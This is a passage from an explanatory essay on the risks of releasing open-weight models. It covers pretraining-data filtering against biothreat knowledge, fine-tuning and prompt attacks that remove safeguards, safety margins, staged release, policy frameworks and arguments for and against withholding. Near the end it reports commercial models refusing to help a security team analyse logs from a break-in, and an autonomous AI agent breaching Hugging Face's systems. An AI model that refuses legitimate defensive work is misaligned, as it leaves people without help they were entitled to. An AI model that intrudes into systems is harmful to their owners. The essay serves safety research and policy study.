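The gap widens almost by definition, because a model that answers everything has a $D$ equal to its accuracy, and larger models are more accurate. The scores are also crude. A model that always complied but guessed every answer would score 0.25, and the multiplication assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, which the multiple-choice test didn't detect, while ablation hardly affected it.

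Even so, the result of this kind of test stays valid longer than a refusal rate. As with OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, a new way to remove refusals doesn't change the result, though a new way to make the model more capable could.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

If the stripped model is too dangerous, the developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model learns in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

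The filter first searched for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 specialist documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checked the rest to separate hazardous material from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

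The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, where always picking the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

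The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered from the training data, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, whereas other researchers had needed only several hundred steps to break earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breakers but restored nothing in the filtered models. This fits the idea that circuit breakers hide knowledge, while filtering prevents the model from learning it.

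Ten thousand training steps is still not a lot, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle is finding good training material. WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This protection differs from a refusal because the attacker has to bring in outside information and can't rely on a cleverer way of getting it out of the weights. It could weaken if later AI models can write the missing material and don't refuse to.

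An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so a model connected to a search engine might be able to find the information it lacks. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

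O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a plan that draws on fifty papers the attacker doesn't understand.

Other teams have had mixed results. In their review, Casper and colleagues cite two more studies in which filtering worked, one by researchers at Anthropic on weapons-related knowledge and one by Lee and colleagues on much smaller models. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and has done worse on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere in its training data, while it learns precise facts from a small number of documents.

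The review also counts gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, although OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from its training data. The reason is hard to tell because model reports often omit how much data the developer filtered. Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter, since people who defend software need much the same knowledge as people who attack it. A filter strict enough for a 6.9B model also may not be strict enough for a much larger one, which may learn more from the few documents the filter misses.

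Developers also have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't remove dangerous knowledge found in a finished model. They could instead train dangerous capabilities into separate parts of the model and leave those parts out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### How big should the margin be?

Filtering doesn't stop later training methods from making the model better at using what it does know. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin. If $s_0$ is the best score the testers got and $T$ is the level they consider dangerous, they would publish the weights only if

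$$s_0 + m < T$$

where $m$ is the margin. Part of $m$ covers ordinary measurement error. A framework document from METR (2025) calls for "appropriate safety margins", and METR explained in an earlier version that they account for uncertainty in measurements. A developer would need that part even if nobody ever invented another method. The part for future methods comes on top and is much harder to estimate.

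The most natural way for a developer to set $m$ is to repeat its release tests on models from one, two and three years ago using today's best methods, then make $m$ at least as large as the biggest gain. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gained nearly 15 points from distillation. If the danger level had been 60%, a ten-point margin would have just caught that model and a five-point margin would have missed it, but nobody in December 2024 had a good reason to choose ten over five.

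More cases would help, but the next gain could still be larger than any so far. Gains also differ by subject, and a 15-point gain on a multiple-choice test may make a large difference in a laboratory or very little.

A margin also needs a time limit. In practice, $m$ only has to last until attackers can download a better model, although in principle it has to cover every method anyone will ever find, because the weights never expire. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. If that continues, a company that releases the weights of a leading hosted model makes its capabilities public only months earlier than they would otherwise be. But repeatedly accepting small margins for this reason could add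 up to the gradual drift towards danger that Wallace and colleagues warn about.

Testers can also add a margin by giving their own team more computing power, better access or an easier version of the task than a real criminal would have. A margin such as "ten times the attacker's budget" is easier to specify than a number of points, but it also has no fixed relationship to later methods. For example, a bigger budget for fine-tuning would not necessarily have covered ablation.

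A large margin also has a drawback, since it would hold back some models that would never have become dangerous, and people would lose whatever they might have done with them. Choosing $m$ therefore requires a judgement about how to weigh those losses against a possible disaster, and better measurements would settle only part of it.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can rely less on the margin by hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights. During that time, the developer can watch for misuse, fix the problems it finds, or decide not to release the weights.

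OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 to publish the largest version. Recent gaps have been much shorter. According to Commey, the weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced, and Kimi K3's followed after eleven days. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners test the model before giving others access.

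A two-week hosted stage is long enough to find some new prompts. It would have been long enough for the suffix attack on Llama 2, but even a wait as long as GPT-2's would have missed ablation, which came eleven months after Llama 2. A hosted stage also doesn't test tampering, because ordinary customers can't edit the weights. To test that, the developer has to give some outsiders the weights or let them fine-tune the model on its own computers.

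Staged release can also give defenders a head start, for example by letting them find and fix software flaws before attackers get the model. Commey calculates how likely this is to work. Suppose defenders put their protection in place at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, attackers get hold of an equally good model elsewhere at a rate of $\lambda$, and the head start lasts $\tau$ years. The chance that a typical defender finishes before attackers have any such model is

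$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for $\mu$, so defenders take about five months on average, and 0.95 for $\lambda$, so attackers take just over a year. With those values, a two-week head start works about 9% of the time and a one-year head start about 70%. The rates are guesses, but the comparison suggests that a short delay mostly gives the developer time for its own checks.

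### What the policy texts ask for

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, an office of the standards agency NIST. It suggests that developers consider a "margin of safety", which could allow for attackers who "continue to acquire new knowledge about how to misuse or augment the model". The margin should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain.

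The draft also advises testers to think about bypasses that may become public later, and about whether the developer could fix them quickly. The developer of an open-weight model could not, which is partly why the draft recommends considering a hosted release first. However, these are only points to "consider", and the agency published them in January 2025 as a second draft for comment. Commey was still citing that draft in 2026.

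The European Union's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has more legal weight. It is part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gives the current threshold as $10^{25}$ training operations. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to *AI Act Documents*.

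Companies that sign the code accept that they will often have to assess and reduce risks with methods that are at least state of the art, and that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work. These checks could reveal attacks invented later, but they are less useful once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that for open-weight models the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation and telling users about risks.

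The November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is also voluntary, but it is the only one of the three written for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. A model should be in the framework's "green zone", where full release is acceptable, only if the risk from modified versions is also acceptable. Riskier models should have a staged or restricted release, and the riskiest should not be released.

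Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after a significant change to a model's training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. Their list doesn't include newly published attacks, although a new attack can change the risk from a frozen model more than any of the listed changes. If a published model turns out to belong in the highest-risk group, the only measures left under the framework are those taken by others, such as the sites that host copies.

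Neither the American draft nor the framework by Tse and colleagues specifies how large the margin should be. A company could follow either in good faith, choose a small margin and publish a model that a stricter company would have withheld.

### The case for withholding and the case against

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Their main reason is that releasing a dangerous model is harder to correct than withholding a safe one. A company can publish a withheld model next year, but it can't undo a release, and later attacks can only make a released model more dangerous.

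Withholding a model works only if attackers have nothing equally good. Özcan and colleagues themselves observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Critics of withholding therefore want to compare each model with the tools people already have. If attackers can already download a similar model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, a new way to jailbreak the next one adds little to what they can do.

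Those critics also argue that open models help defenders, and an incident in July 2026 gives them some support. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack code. The team did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

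Commey, who recounts the episode, warns that it wasn't a controlled comparison and doesn't show that open weights would have prevented the break-in. A private copy for approved security teams might have worked just as well. The example is also from hacking, where defenders can use a model to find flaws and then fix them. Wide access to a model that can help with dangerous pathogens has no such obvious benefit for defence.

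Commey argues that withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers. A spy agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign one, but a small hospital probably can't. If a group finds a substitute at rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. An immediate release raises the group's chance of having the model or a substitute by then by the same amount.

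| Group | Rate $\lambda$ | Added by release, after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Casual attackers with no other source | 0 | 1.00 |

With these illustrative rates, release helps casual attackers most, then defenders, then skilled attackers. Other rates can put skilled attackers ahead of defenders. For example, if skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82 for the skilled attackers and 0.22 for the defenders.

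Later attacks matter most for casual misuse. Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove a model's safeguards from the start, but that the safeguards permanently deter 62% of casual misuse. The history of earlier models suggests that this share falls as people post working jailbreak suffixes and upload edited versions that anyone can download. If it fell to 20% (an invented number), casual misuse would rise from 38% to 80% of what it would be without safeguards. Allowing for this would make Commey's analysis less favourable to open release.

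Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, keeping the model hosted in 18%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, keeping it hosted was best in 32%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, so they don't show how likely each policy is to be right. Nobody has yet measured the most important inputs, including how quickly real attackers and defenders find substitutes.

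The two sides disagree most about a model that would be the most capable open-weight model in a dangerous field. Attackers have no substitute for it yet, so its developer can't justify release by pointing to existing tools and has to rely on its own tests, with whatever margin it has chosen. The disagreement is smallest for models well behind what people can already download, because even a very good new attack on one would give attackers little they don't already have.
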